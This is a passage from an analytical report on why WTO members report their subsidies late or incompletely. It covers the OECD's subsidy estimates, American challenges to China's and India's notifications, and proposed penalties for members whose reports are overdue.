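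State ownership adds to the difficulty. The OECD's *Quantifying the role of state enterprises in industrial subsidies* (2024) describes state enterprises as both recipients and providers of subsidies, for instance when they sell finance or inputs to other firms below market prices. The OECD (2026) reported that firms more than a quarter owned by the state received substantially more support than private competitors, partly because many are in heavy industries that borrow a great deal. The OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* paper on energy inputs put the average subsidy at 2 to 3 US cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity between 2010 and 2020. Large energy suppliers tend to be majority state-owned, so this support, too, may pass from one company to another without passing through the government budget.

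### Announcements and farm support

Global Trade Alert, an independent database of government measures that affect foreign competitors, records policies one by one, often as soon as a government announces them. It is therefore faster than any notification, but its entries need sorting before anyone can use them to measure how complete notifications are. For example, its *Germany* entry for 18 December 2025 records the launch of a €30 billion fund for "future-oriented sectors", classifies it as a state loan, lists all firms as eligible and gives no implementation date.

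The fund's announced €30 billion is almost three times the whole German shadow notification for 2006, but it may add little to what Germany must report. If the fund lent all of it at two percentage points below the market rate, the benefit would be €600 million a year. If it charged market rates, there would be no subsidy. If every firm could borrow on equal terms, the loans might not be specific, and Germany would not have to report them. Adding up announced amounts would therefore greatly exaggerate what is missing from the reports.

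In the German case, whole programmes were missing, but a shadow notification of farm support can differ from the official figure even when the government has reported the programme. Economists who reconstruct a missing or late DS:1 table must calculate price support with a formula from the Agreement on Agriculture. They multiply the gap between the government's guaranteed price and a fixed reference price from the past by the quantity of production eligible for the guarantee. Suppose the guaranteed price is $300 a tonne, the reference price is $200, and farmers grow 50 million tonnes, of which the government buys 10 million. If the whole crop was eligible, the support is $5 billion. If only the purchased part was eligible, it is $1 billion. A shadow figure five times the official one may therefore reflect a dispute about eligibility.

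### How far valuation can shift the results

The most detailed objection to the OECD's figures concerns the market interest rate it uses to value Chinese loans. Li (2026), in *China Subsidy Estimates Depend on an Interest-Rate Yardstick*, argues that the OECD measures Chinese borrowers against China's loan prime rate, a reference rate for bank lending to customers. For other countries, it starts from the lower rates at which banks lend to each other. Li, a researcher at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, notes that almost 49 per cent of new Chinese loans in March 2026 had interest rates below the loan prime rate. Many of those borrowers may have got lower rates simply because they were safe customers.

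Li tested the effect on 147 large listed Chinese firms for the years 2019 to 2024, changing only the benchmark. The loan prime rate gave an estimate of cheap borrowing 5.65 times as high as the Chinese interbank rate did, and 16.68 times as high as the government bond yield did. The multiples can be this large because the subsidy is a small difference between two rates. If a firm pays 3 per cent, a benchmark of 3.1 per cent gives a gap of 0.1 points, while a benchmark of 3.5 per cent gives a gap of 0.5 points, which makes the subsidy five times as large.

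However, the test leaves out the risk premium, the extra interest a commercial lender would charge a risky borrower, which the OECD's full method adds to the benchmark. With a premium of 2 points, the gaps in this example become 2.5 and 2.1 points, so the choice of benchmark changes the result by about a fifth. Li accepts that the OECD's estimate would not fall by the multiples in the test. The criticism still matters, because a lending rate already allows for some risk and adding a full premium could count part of it twice. The firm-level inputs are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how large the error is.

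The dispute does not affect estimates of grants and tax concessions, because their value does not depend on a benchmark rate. It also has little effect on the German gap, which consists almost entirely of budget payments and tax relief that the German authorities valued themselves. The evidence that Germany's large, well-run government left out most of its notifiable support is therefore much stronger than any estimate of how much cheap lending is missing from China's notifications. The company studies make large omissions of cheap loans likely, but they cannot determine the percentage omitted.

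Michael Thöne, who co-wrote the German study, proposed in IISD's *Blowing the whistle on poor subsidy notifications at the WTO* that independent shadow notifications could partly make up for the lack of penalties. Such checks depend on what governments and companies publish. Some disclosure rules have become stricter. Italy has required firms to publish the subsidies they receive from Italian authorities since 2017, and American accounting rules have required similar disclosures since 2021. In China, by contrast, many firms that once itemised their grants now give a single total, the OECD reports, and several large state-owned aerospace companies no longer put their accounts online. As a result, the OECD could not estimate 2024 subsidies to aerospace firms based in China.

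## Members' challenges to each other's notifications

Governments also check one another's notifications, and they can obtain evidence that researchers cannot. For example, a government investigating subsidised imports can question the foreign exporters that received the money. But governments usually compete with the governments they accuse. Most of the public record consists of American complaints about China, written by officials whose job is to find foreign subsidies. Other documents confirm many of the dates and lists in these complaints, but the officials' judgements about what China left out are harder to check.

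### China's filings since 2006

China joined the WTO in December 2001 and first reported its subsidies in 2006. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which runs American trade policy, and the U.S. Department of Commerce give the most detailed history of China's filings in their *Subsidies Enforcement Annual Report to the Congress* (2025). Their account omits China's report for 2019 and 2020. That report is in the database described in *Two Decades of Chinese Industry Subsidies* (2025) by Xiang, Yin and Zi, three Geneva economists who digitised China's notifications for 2001 to 2022.

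The delays below are counted from the 30 June deadline after the last year each filing covers. The periods given for the last two filings are based on the usual two-year pattern.

| Filed | Years covered | Delay | What critics said was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2001–2004 | About a year | Central support for steel, aluminium, fishing and other industries; all provincial and local programmes |
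| 2011 | 2005–2008 | Over two years | The same |
| October 2015 | 2009–2014 | Three to four months | The same |
| July 2016 | 2001–2014, sub-central only | About a year | All but a very small sample of sub-central programmes |
| 2018 | 2015–2016 | Over a year | Much of the support for steel, aluminium, semiconductors and fishing |
| July 2019 | 2017–2018 | A month at most | Important programmes, mainly sub-central |
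| By 2023 | 2019–2020 | – | – |
| July 2023 | 2021–2022 | A month at most | Industrial subsidies; the report mostly covered welfare and other programmes that China did not need to notify |
| By April 2026 | 2023–2024 | Ten months at most | No named programmes, but the EU complained of "opacity" in April 2026 |

China's early reports arrived years late, but recent ones have come much closer to the deadline. The early delays were worse than the table suggests, because those filings covered several overdue cycles at once. China did not report its 2009 subsidies until October 2015, more than four years after the report was due. It sent the 2018 report the day before its Trade Policy Review, which suggests that an approaching review can prompt a member to report.

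As China's reports became more punctual, American complaints focused on their content. The 2019 report covered about 500 programmes, with at least two from every province, autonomous region and centrally administered city, and even the United States called it "a minor step forward". The United States counted just over 150 programmes in the 2023 report, while Xiang and colleagues count 446 programmes active in 2022. They probably divided the same material into programmes differently, so the lower count does not establish that China cut its reporting by two-thirds.

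The United States also accuses China of listing programmes that need no notification. According to Xiang and colleagues, China says that its notifications cover more than subsidies to goods, which would explain some of these entries. Listing such programmes breaks no rule, but it raises the number of programmes without giving competitors any information they need.

### The American lists of 2011

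In October 2011 the United States gave the WTO lists of nearly 200 Chinese subsidy programmes and 50 Indian ones that the two governments had not notified, according to USTR's *United States Details China and India Subsidy Programs in Submission to WTO* (2011). China had reported only once, five years earlier. India had just filed a report covering 2003 to 2009, its first in almost ten years, which listed three export subsidies.

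The lists confirm the totals. The WTO's *Request from the United States to India Pursuant to Article 25.10* (2011) contains 27 central and 23 state entries. The WTO's *Request from the United States to China Pursuant to Article 25.10* (2011) contains more than 175 entries, over 100 of them from provincial and local governments. Formally, these were the requests that must come before a counter-notification, but USTR already called them counter-notifications.

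American officials had found the Chinese measures in three ways:

- In October 2010 USTR had opened an investigation into Chinese support for green technology under American trade law.
- Three earlier sets of WTO disputes had exposed tax breaks, export-brand subsidies and a wind-power fund.
- The Department of Commerce had investigated subsidised imports from China in order to set countervailing duties.

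For India, they relied on similar duty investigations, some by other countries, and on published policy documents. They left many Chinese programmes off the list because each benefited a particular company and the details included confidential business information, which can prevent a government from publicly naming a subsidy it knows about.

The entries are not all separate programmes. Seven of the 23 entries for Indian states cite the same Jharkhand industrial policy. The Chinese list includes the city of Wenzhou's rules on brand awards twice, under different translations of the title. It also contains nine general plans, catalogues and similar texts that take effect only together with other measures. It cites Article 8 of China's constitution as part of the legal basis for one tax preference. The entries give titles and legal references rather than amounts, so the lists are good evidence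 that many measures went unreported but provide little information about how much money was involved.

One national initiative to promote "famous export brands" accounted for 83 of the Chinese local measures. The United States inferred that the total number of unreported local subsidies must be large. That is plausible, but this initiative may have been unusually popular with local governments, and a trade dispute had already led investigators to look for it.

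Many of the Chinese measures had ended by 2011. China had agreed in 2007 and 2008 to repeal the tax breaks, and it had repealed the brand subsidies or let them lapse after the United States, Mexico and Guatemala opened disputes in 2008. The United States still asked China to notify these measures. When China reported some discontinued local programmes in July 2016, American officials objected that this added little to transparency, although it was the kind of information the United States had requested. Their objection was reasonable with regard to the delay, since a competitor that has already lost sales gains little from learning the cause years later.

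China filed its second notification before the end of 2011, within three months of the document of 6 October in which the United States stated that China had filed only once. The challenge may have hastened the filing, though China could already have been preparing it. The notification included no provincial or local programmes, even though the United States had just listed more than 100. China did not report such programmes separately until almost five years later, and many of those it then included had first come up in American disputes.

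In 2015 the United States made a third counter-notification about China, on industries that the Chinese government calls strategic and emerging (USTR and U.S. Department of Commerce, 2016). China had still not reported hundreds of measures from the earlier lists. A year later the lists together covered more than 400 Chinese measures, according to a report to Congress (USTR and U.S. Department of Commerce, 2017).

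India's reporting also remained late. The WTO reported that in October 2026 the SCM Committee was still examining overdue Indian notifications from earlier cycles. At some point India filed a report that covers state as well as central programmes, unlike its reports for 2003 to 2009. It is unclear whether the American list prompted the change.

### A request about fishing subsidies

Written questions are less confrontational than counter-notifications, but a government can leave them unanswered for years, as China did with American questions about its fishing subsidies.

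In 2015 the United States formally asked China to disclose all its support for fisheries. According to USTR and the U.S. Department of Commerce, China's notification that October left out support for wild-capture fishing, and its 2018 notification greatly under-reported it. When China joined the WTO, it promised to run an "enquiry point" that would supply trade-related laws and rules on request. In 2020 the United States asked the enquiry point for measures on fishing and semiconductors, and China rejected the request, in the American view "without a valid reason". The American report does not include any reason China gave, so outsiders cannot judge whether the refusal was justified.

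In July 2023 China filed its notification for 2021 and 2022. The United States responded with a long set of written questions about local programmes in the notification and programmes missing from it. The Committee discussed the notification in April and October 2024, and the United States sent a second long set of questions that year. The follow-up suggests that China had answered at least part of the first set. However, in its report for 2025, the United States still listed fishing among the industries whose subsidies China had not fully disclosed. That year, ten years after its original request, it again asked the Committee for information on programmes for which China "did not provide transparency", according to USTR.

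An exchange with Türkiye went much faster. On 22 November 2024 Türkiye sent the United States written questions about new American rules on countervailing duties, and the United States replied in writing three weeks later, on 13 December. The comparison is somewhat unfair to China, because American officials had written and published the rules themselves. A question about local fishing subsidies may require a national ministry to collect figures from dozens of other offices, though that work can hardly account for ten years.

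### Less partisan checks on China's reports

In its 2024 Trade Policy Review of China, the WTO Secretariat, which has no commercial rivalry with the country, described an "overall lack of transparency" in government support, according to XM's news article *China's industrial support programmes lack transparency, WTO says*. The Secretariat could not determine the size of the government funds that buy shares in key industries. It also thought that poor information might feed the debate about what some see as overcapacity in industries from semiconductors to shipbuilding.

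This supports the American complaint about opacity, but it does not support every claim the Americans make about scale. USTR and the U.S. Department of Commerce cite an estimate that almost 2,000 such funds existed in 2021 and had raised about $1 trillion. The Secretariat could neither confirm nor refute such a figure, and money that a fund has raised is not the same as a subsidy.

Xiang and colleagues reach a more favourable view of China's notifications. They tested them in three ways:

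1. They looked for the original Chinese documents behind the notified programmes. They found those for every central programme and more than a third of the local ones. With indirect sources such as news reports, they could confirm at least 70 per cent of the entries, which held 99 per cent of the reported money.
2. They searched a Chinese legal database for new tax preferences from 2021. Twelve clearly required notification, and China had reported all twelve. It had not reported one borderline case.
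3. They collected 3,559 mentions of Chinese subsidies from American duty investigations. After they removed vague ones, about 80 per cent matched a programme that China had notified.

The third test is the most relevant to the American accusations because it starts from evidence that American investigators gathered. Xiang and colleagues also found no sign that the unmatched mentions clustered in particular kinds of industry, as they might if China were hiding support for strategic sectors. But their estimates were imprecise, so China could still have omitted some subsidies selectively.

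The 80 per cent figure is a share of mentions, so a programme that came up in thirty investigations presumably counts thirty times. Unlike the figure for Germany's notification, it does not measure completeness. The test also appears to ignore dates, so a programme counts as covered even if China notified it only after American investigators had found it. China's entries are also broad, with an average annual budget of 12.6 billion yuan for a central programme, which makes a match easier to find.

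Export credits were the most common unmatched item, followed by grants to firms that list on a stock exchange and exemptions from stamp tax. Xiang and colleagues argue that such measures may not be specific enough to require notification. That could justify omitting the stamp-tax exemptions, one of which was on the American list in 2011, but not subsidised export credits, which are specific by definition. China could leave those credits out only if the lenders charged commercial rates or if some other part of the definition of a subsidy did not apply.

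China also gives amounts for only about a third of its central entries. Tax preferences make up about 60 per cent of these entries and have no amounts, and about a fifth of the yearly figures for the rest are missing. Xiang and colleagues treat missing amounts as natural for tax breaks, but a government can estimate the revenue it gives up, as Germany did in its domestic subsidy reports.

The direct support that China quantifies in its notifications equals about 0.8 per cent of its GDP. In April 2026 the United States told the Committee that Chinese subsidies amount to around 4.5 per cent of GDP, citing studies by the International Monetary Fund. The ratio of the two figures does not measure how complete China's notifications are, because the notified amount excludes tax breaks and below-market loans from state banks.

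The dispute about loans is partly legal. Only a government or "public body" can give a subsidy directly. Xiang and colleagues write that WTO rulings have favoured China on the role of state-owned companies, and the rulings did establish that state ownership alone does not make a company a public body. But in DS379, the first of the two cases they cite, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the American finding that China's state-owned commercial banks were public bodies. China therefore cannot rely on that case to leave those banks' cheap loans out of its reports.

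Xiang and colleagues thank officials at China's WTO mission for information, so their study is not fully independent either. It is still the better guide to what the notifications contain, because it compares entries with documents and reports the results. The Secretariat's finding concerns forms of support that the study does not cover, such as state investment funds. Both can be correct if China reports most of its formal budget and tax programmes but omits much of the support it gives through banks and funds.

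### China's replies and its own complaints

China has mostly replied in the Committee by disputing the terms of the debate and criticising American policy. In April 2026 the United States, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada blamed Chinese subsidies for excess industrial capacity. According to Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, China answered that "overcapacity" had no clear definition and lay outside the Committee's remit. It attributed its competitiveness to innovation, open markets and economies of scale, and argued that the government could not afford to sustain such a large manufacturing sector through subsidies.

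Even if all this is right, it does not answer the complaint about missing notifications, because a government must report a specific subsidy whether or not the money made an industry competitive.

China's main counter-charge concerns two American laws from 2022. The CHIPS and Science Act pays companies to build semiconductor factories in the United States, and the Inflation Reduction Act offers tax credits for clean energy and electric cars. China has repeatedly told the Committee that both laws discriminate against foreign producers and break WTO rules. The United States replied in 2024 that the support was lawful and that it had published the measures.

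According to Kanth, China went into more detail about the CHIPS Act in April 2025. It objected to a condition that prevents recipients from building or expanding advanced factories in certain countries for ten years. It also accused the United States of a double standard. In January 2020 the United States and two other members had proposed that governments granting "excessively large subsidies" should have to prove that the subsidies did no serious harm, but in November 2024 the Department of Commerce awarded one chip company $7.86 billion. The American delegation answered that it would not apologise for protecting its supply chains, and called the situation "a problem of China's making".

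China's Ministry of Commerce (2025) repeats the charge of discriminatory subsidies in its annual report on American compliance with WTO rules, which it has published since 2023. This report and its American counterpart both come from interested parties.

The charge of a double standard is partly fair as a criticism of American subsidy policy, but it has less to do with transparency. China could quote the size of the chip award because the American government had announced it, while the Secretariat could not establish the size of China's investment funds. Publishing figures at home does not fulfil the duty to notify, but it lets other governments check a notification against them.

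### The accusers' own records

The United States has not always reported on time, as the German government pointed out when critics attacked Germany's record. It has been quicker more recently. The Committee examined the US 2023 report in April 2024, so the report was at most ten months late.

The EU has been slower in some recent cases. In April 2024, almost three years after the deadline, the Committee was still reviewing an EU notification for 2021. It did not take up the last four member state reports for 2025, from Croatia, Luxembourg, Portugal and Romania, until October 2026.

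American officials say that they work to notify the subsidies of individual states, and they cite this when pressing other members about sub-central programmes. The WTO's data offer some support, since the United States reported more subsidies for 2019 and 2020 than any other member. Xiang and colleagues describe it as the most frequent user of industrial subsidies based on this count, but the count depends on how fully a government reports and how finely it divides its programmes, as well as on how much it subsidises. A long list can still have large gaps, and nothing comparable to the German shadow notification shows how complete the American list is.

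The EU has a weaker case when it criticises other members over local subsidies. Xiang and colleagues attribute China's inclusion of sub-central programmes for the years from 2015 to an EU request. But Germany, the EU's largest economy, left out about 150 of its states' programmes for 2006, so the omission of local programmes is probably not unique to China.

### Has a missing notification ever decided a dispute?

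The outcome of a WTO dispute appears never to have depended on a failure to notify a subsidy. Governments have added claims that a member failed to notify to cases about the subsidies themselves, but those cases have usually ended before anyone ruled on the claims.

In December 2010 the United States challenged a Chinese fund for makers of wind-power equipment (case DS419). It mainly claimed that the fund favoured manufacturers that used Chinese parts, which WTO rules prohibit, and it also claimed that China had failed to notify the fund. China cancelled the measure in 2011, and the case never reached a panel, the group of experts that hears a WTO complaint. But China had still not notified the wind-power subsidies by October 2011, when the United States asked it to do so in a list circulated by the WTO.

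A case about Chinese car parts, DS450, also did not reach a panel. According to USTR (2012), the United States objected in 2012 to grants and other benefits that depended on exports, and alleged that China had broken its transparency obligations.

A notification claim has succeeded at least once, in a dispute over Indian sugar. Australia, Brazil and Guatemala complained about India's support for sugar in 2019. In December 2021 the panel found that the support broke WTO rules and, on a claim by Australia, that India had also breached its duties to notify it. India would have lost the case even without the notification finding. It appealed in January 2022, but the Appellate Body had been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. The appeal therefore kept the panel's findings from becoming binding.

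Withholding information is riskier in an American duty investigation. If a foreign government or company does not supply what the Department of Commerce asks for, the department can rely on unfavourable assumptions. In 2024 it wrote its method for doing so into its regulations. The department had 37 countervailing duty orders on Chinese products at the end of 2016 and 87 in January 2025. These duties apply only to goods sold in the United States, so they put no direct pressure on China to report subsidies for products it sells elsewhere.

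## Why governments report late or not at all

In April 2012 the chair of the SCM Committee, who had been reading out the names of late members to little effect, asked them to explain the delay. The late members included China, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand and the EU (on behalf of Austria and Greece). Members blamed technical problems, limited capacity and the difficulty of coordinating ministries. These explanations may have been true, but a government that preferred not to report would have given the same ones, so the pattern of who reports what is better evidence of their reasons.

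### Five explanations and what should follow from them

| Explanation | What should follow if it is true |
|---|---|
| Weak administration | Poor and small states miss most reports of every kind |
| Unclear rules on what counts | Governments do worse on reports that need legal judgement than on reports of plain facts |
| Fear of self-incrimination | Governments that could report everything leave out the subsidies most open to challenge |
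| No penalty | Even capable governments neglect reports that bring them no benefit |
| Waiting for others | Filing rises and falls together among neighbours and rivals |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. The lack of a penalty and the treaty's vague wording apply to every member, and neither has changed much since 2000. They may help explain why so few reports arrive, but they cannot by themselves explain why some members file and others do not, or why the submission rate has fallen. The rate could fall if governments wait for others to report, because each missing report gives the remaining members less reason to file.

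Scholars have had the same argument about treaties in general. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that governments mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign, and that when they fail, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, limited capacity and the time it takes to change practice at home. Critics of this view say governments choose to break rules when they stand to gain more than they lose. The disagreement matters in practice because help can fix a ministry's lack of staff, but a ministry that prefers secrecy could accept the help and still withhold the information.

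### Which members comply with reporting duties in general

*Supply of Policy Information in the World Trade Organization* (Karlas and Parízek, 2019) was the first systematic statistical study of why governments report late or not at all. It covers the years 1995 to 2014 and includes only those of the WTO's roughly 170 notification duties that apply once or recur at regular intervals.

One study found that compliance ranged from below 20 per cent for some members to well above 80 per cent for others. It tested five explanations concerning states' trade policy preferences and institutions, and found support for four. Administrative capacity and membership in international organisations stood out. Compliance also rose strongly with the size of a member's economy.

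The result for capacity supports Chayes and Chayes. The result for economic size is harder to interpret, because a large economy has more officials but also more trade at stake and more rivals who will notice a missing report. Large economies presumably also run more subsidies that a rival might want to challenge. If fear of exposure decided whether governments file at all, large economies should file less often than small ones, but they file more often. They could still leave sensitive programmes out of their reports, which a count of reports would not reveal.

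The study covers many duties besides subsidy reporting, and its data end before the submission rate for subsidy reports fell to recent levels. Its explanations are also hard to separate because rich countries with capable administrations tend to belong to many international organisations.

Hoda found a similar link between members' size and their reporting of subsidies. Using Secretariat data up to the end of 2022, he described the G20 members' record on subsidy notifications as "splendid", apart from South Africa's. Yet six G20 members had still not filed for 2023 ten months after the deadline. The two findings are compatible if large economies usually file eventually, but often late.

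Some reports arrive too late to be of much use. Türkiye submitted its farm-support reports for 2002 to 2004 in July 2017, according to U.S. Wheat Associates' *Delinquency, Obfuscation and Transparency at the World Trade Organization*. The association has an interest in the matter because it represents wheat exporters who compete with subsidised farmers abroad, but its point is sound.

### Do disputes make governments report more?

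No WTO member faces a penalty for missing subsidy reports, so researchers cannot compare members that do with members that do not. In *Shining Light on Regulatory Policies*, Davis and Li (2023) studied enforcement indirectly by asking whether governments report more after closely observing a WTO dispute.

WTO members must give notice of proposed rules on food safety, animal and plant health, product standards and labelling if the rules may affect trade. Davis and Li, two political scientists at Harvard, studied 78,683 of these notices that 135 members sent between January 1995 and September 2022. They concentrated on third parties, which are members that join a dispute to follow the arguments and comment on them, without bringing or facing a complaint.

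The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a government sends 10 notices a year before it first joins a dispute and 18 afterwards, while similar governments that stay out go from 10 to 12. Its notices grew by a factor of 1.8 and theirs by a factor of 1.2. Dividing 1.8 by 1.2 gives 1.5, so the estimated effect of joining the dispute is a 50 per cent increase. To find similar governments, Davis and Li matched members on earlier participation in disputes, past notices, income, trade, tariffs, democracy and quality of administration.

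Governments that joined a dispute as third parties for the first time sent 53 to 77 per cent more notices than comparable members, and the effect lasted at least four years. Governments that brought a complaint sent about a third more in the year they filed it, but the increase did not last beyond that year. Governments that were the target of a complaint did not change their reporting.

Davis and Li also looked at Mexico's 2008 complaint against American rules for "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. Other countries that depended on tuna exports then sent 17 to 35 per cent more notices of technical rules. Their notices of health rules did not increase, which makes sense because the dispute concerned labelling.

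These results are good evidence that involvement in disputes and reporting go together, but weaker evidence that one causes the other. A government may join its first dispute just as it is hiring trade lawyers, who would also improve its reporting. Davis and Li mention that China joined many disputes to learn how the system worked. They found no significant difference between third parties and comparable members in the five years before the dispute, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A rise in notices could also mean that a government was writing more rules rather than reporting a larger share of them.

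Davis and Li attribute the increase to both deterrence and learning, but the details seem to favour learning. The effect came mainly from a member's first dispute, and governments facing a complaint showed no increase, even though they had the most immediate reason to fear enforcement. (Davis and Li suggest that these governments had resisted the rules all along.) Disputes may therefore improve reporting largely by teaching officials what the rules require, which is closer to building capacity than to punishment.

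The findings may not carry over to subsidy reports. Davis and Li call the notices discretionary. The duty to send one is binding, but it arises only when a government drafts a new rule and judges that the rule could affect trade. Outsiders don't know how many notices a government should have sent, so the study counts notices and cannot measure compliance. Subsidy reports, by contrast, have a fixed deadline, so everyone can see when one is missing.

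Subsidy reports also differ in content from notices of new regulations. A government that writes a new labelling rule has a reason to tell foreign exporters about it, because they need to know the rule to comply with it. A subsidy report describes money the government has already given to its own producers, and its main foreign readers are likely to be those producers' competitors.

The study also provides little evidence about governments that do not report. It leaves out members that never sent a notice. Davis and Li convert the counts to logarithms in a way that treats a year with one notice the same as a year with none, so a single notice after years without any would not register as an improvement.

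Still, a poor country can report a great deal. Uganda, one of the least developed countries, sent fewer than five notices a year in the 1990s but has sent more than 200 a year since 2010.

### Who has the information, and who has to report it

Robert Wolfe, a Canadian political scientist, has studied WTO transparency through documents and confidential interviews in Geneva and Paris. He and Terry Collins-Williams, a former trade negotiator for Canada, concluded that the WTO gave a less clear view of the trading system than it should (Collins-Williams and Wolfe 2010). In *Is World Trade Organization Information Good Enough?* (2018), Wolfe considered why governments do not notify.

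Wolfe argues that reporting works best when one agency makes a policy, reports it and uses other countries' reports. Health rules come close to this ideal. The officials who attend the WTO's committee on food safety and animal and plant health are often the experts responsible for such rules at home, and they need to know what other countries are doing. To report subsidies, the trade ministry usually needs figures from other ministries and from provinces, which gain nothing by supplying them. Wolfe adds that delegates to the SCM Committee typically answer to treasury ministries, whose interest in public spending differs from that of the ministries and local governments that run the programmes.

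Even a country with plenty of officials can have this problem. In China, according to research by the legal scholar Henry Gao that Wolfe cites, other ministries may see a request from the trade ministry as an attempt to take power from them. The Ministry of Finance outranks the trade ministry and has little reason to obey it. Many local officials do not know the WTO rules, and officials in general give low priority to work that benefits only foreigners, such as translation. China's early reports may therefore have left out all provincial and local programmes for reasons other than secrecy, although Gao's account does not rule secrecy out.

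Developing countries also attribute most reporting failures to a lack of capacity and resources. According to Hoda, they gave this explanation when some members proposed penalties for late reports, citing high staff turnover and the difficulty of coordinating agencies. Kwa and Lunenborg likewise describe the existing duties as burdensome. The developing countries were arguing against penalties they might have faced, so their explanation needs support from other evidence.

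Hoda, a deputy director-general of the WTO in the late 1990s, recalls one delegation telling the Secretariat that it had two officials in Geneva to deal with every international organisation there, and two more in its capital. He considers the shortage of people to gather information a more serious obstacle than unfamiliarity with the rules. By the end of 2022, according to his figures, 22 of the 35 least developed countries in the WTO had filed none of the four subsidy reports that fell due between 2015 and 2021.

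A lack of staff does not explain why the same countries do better on some duties than on others. Hoda found that 29 of the 35 had never filed the report on import and export restrictions that members have owed every two years since 2012. They did somewhat better on import licensing and farm support. Wolfe notes that the report on restrictions requires a government to collect information from many agencies, including customs and security services, and to say why each restriction is legal under WTO rules. He finds that complying is generally harder the more a government has to interpret or justify. Subsidy reports require similar judgements. But the comparison with farm support is imperfect, because the least developed countries need to report it only every two years, while other members report annually.

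Rich countries also neglect some reports. Hoda describes the record of Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United States on the annual import licensing questionnaire as below par, and that of New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland as poor. These governments all have enough officials to answer it, and it asks mostly for facts. The questionnaire dates from 1971, and some of its questions have no connection with any current obligation. Most likely, the governments see little use in answering and lose nothing if they don't. They seem to have little reason to hide their licensing procedures, so their record is some of the clearest evidence that the lack of a penalty matters.

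Some very small countries report regularly, so a small administration does not make reporting impossible. Hoda notes that almost all WTO members in Caricom, a group of Caribbean states, have a good record on subsidy notifications. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines has also filed nearly all its farm reports. These states may have few subsidies to describe, or they may help one another.

Capacity is also partly a choice. Hoda argues that countries with a tiny share of world trade cannot justify paying for a large staff to follow trade policy, and that their subsidies hardly affect anyone else. A finance minister who leaves the post of notification officer vacant may be making a sensible decision. Chayes and Chayes would describe this vacancy as a lack of capacity, while their critics would describe the same vacancy as a choice.

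### Fear of giving rivals evidence

A government might also not report a subsidy because it suspects that the subsidy is illegal and that rivals would use the report against it. Baliño writes that notifications can be a significant factor in legal disputes.

Wolfe thinks notifying a measure may reduce a government's legal risk rather than increase it. He suspects that notified measures rarely end up in disputes, especially if a committee has discussed them. He cites a handful of fish-related notifications that 13 members made in 2015, none of which had led to a dispute as far as he knew. He also mentions a WTO panel that treated notifying a regional trade agreement as a condition for claiming special treatment for it. In such a case, failing to notify would increase the legal risk.

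Wolfe presents this as a hypothesis, and his example gives it little support. Disputes are so rare that a handful of notifications would probably have led to none anyway. Governments may also have notified only their safest programmes. Even without a dispute, a competitor could use a notified subsidy as grounds for asking its own government to impose countervailing duties.

To test properly whether governments leave out programmes for fear of a challenge, researchers would need to know which programmes a government left out and how vulnerable each was. The evidence on China from Xiang and colleagues is mixed. Export credits, which are easy to challenge if subsidised, were missing most often, but the omissions were not clearly concentrated in strategic industries.

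### Waiting for others to go first

Governments may also wait to report until their competitors do. A country that publishes its steel subsidies while a rival hides its own gives the rival information and gets none in return.

There is little research on why governments report late or not at all. According to Davis and Li, Karlas and Parízek found evidence that governments report more regularly when others do. However, the five explanations Karlas and Parízek say they tested concern a state's own preferences and institutions, so their study is weak support for this claim.

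The regional pattern is consistent with imitation. Caricom members mostly report, while all six Gulf monarchies had not reported for the 2023 cycle by April 2024. But neighbours resemble each other in other ways too. The Gulf states, for example, all have large state-owned industries that could be awkward to report on. A better test would be whether a government becomes more likely to file in the years after its main competitor does. The Secretariat's records of filing dates would make this test possible for subsidies.

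### Silence by small members, omission by large ones

Small members may file no report because they lack the capacity to prepare one, while large members may file reports but leave out subsidies they have an incentive not to disclose. The available data support the first explanation better than the second.

Least developed countries are much more likely than other members to go several cycles without filing. According to Hoda's figures, 63 per cent of them filed nothing in four cycles. Among other members, the share was at most 27 per cent, based on the Committee chair's statements. In April 2021, 57 members had still not filed for 2015, so at most 57 can have missed all four cycles from 2015 to 2021. Subtracting the 22 least developed countries that filed nothing leaves at most 35 of the other 129 members.

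The difference between least developed countries and other members is smaller for a single deadline. By April 2024, about 10 of the 35 least developed countries (29 per cent) had filed for 2023. Among all other members outside the EU, the rate was about 39 per cent, assuming Croatia was the only EU member that had not filed. A lack of staff therefore seems to explain years without reporting better than it explains a single missed deadline, which is common among richer countries too.

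Some developing countries outside the poorest group also go long periods without reporting. The WTO offers them its training on subsidy notifications too if they have filed nothing for at least four cycles. Besides having less administrative capacity, the least developed countries trade little, so other governments have less reason to press them for a report. Separating the effect of low capacity from that of low trade would require data on how many officials each government assigns to notifications, and on whether reporting improves when it assigns more.

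The WTO's monitoring gives large members an incentive to file incomplete reports. The chair reads out the names of members that have filed nothing, so a large member can avoid being named by filing a partial report. Nobody names the programmes it left out unless another government has found them.

Germany's omissions fit this account, since its government clearly had the capacity to report more. Indifference, or a narrow view of what it had to notify, is a more likely explanation than concealment, because Germany had already published most of the missing amounts in its own subsidy report. The case for deliberate concealment is stronger where a government also keeps the figures from its own public, as China does with its state investment funds, but even there the motive is uncertain.

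Small members may omit just as large a share of their subsidies when they do report. Testing this would require shadow notifications like the German one for a range of countries, including some of the Caribbean states that report regularly.

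## Attempts to raise compliance

WTO members have proposed penalties for late reports, deadlines for answering questions, training for officials, closer monitoring, and publication on government websites. They have adopted the training and monitoring, which carry no sanctions, but have not agreed on penalties or deadlines. Meanwhile, the submission rate has fallen.

### Penalties for late reports

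The most forceful attempt was a draft decision that the United States proposed in October 2017. Ministers failed to agree on it at their conference in Buenos Aires soon afterward. Argentina, Costa Rica, the EU and Japan co-sponsored a new version in November 2018, and Australia and Taiwan soon joined them. The text, which Kwa and Lunenborg reprint, covered only the goods agreements and needed consensus in the General Council, the WTO's main decision-making body between ministerial conferences.

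The sponsors borrowed the idea from the WTO's sanctions against members that do not pay their dues:

| Time overdue | Proposed for missing notifications | Existing rule for unpaid dues |
|---|---|---|
| One to two years | No chairing of WTO bodies; other members may ignore its questions in Trade Policy Reviews; a surcharge on its dues, with 5 per cent as the suggested figure; special mention in the General Council | No chairing of WTO bodies; no documents sent to its delegation; special mention in the General Council |
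| Two to three years | The label "Inactive Member"; speaks after all other members in formal meetings | No access to the members' website |
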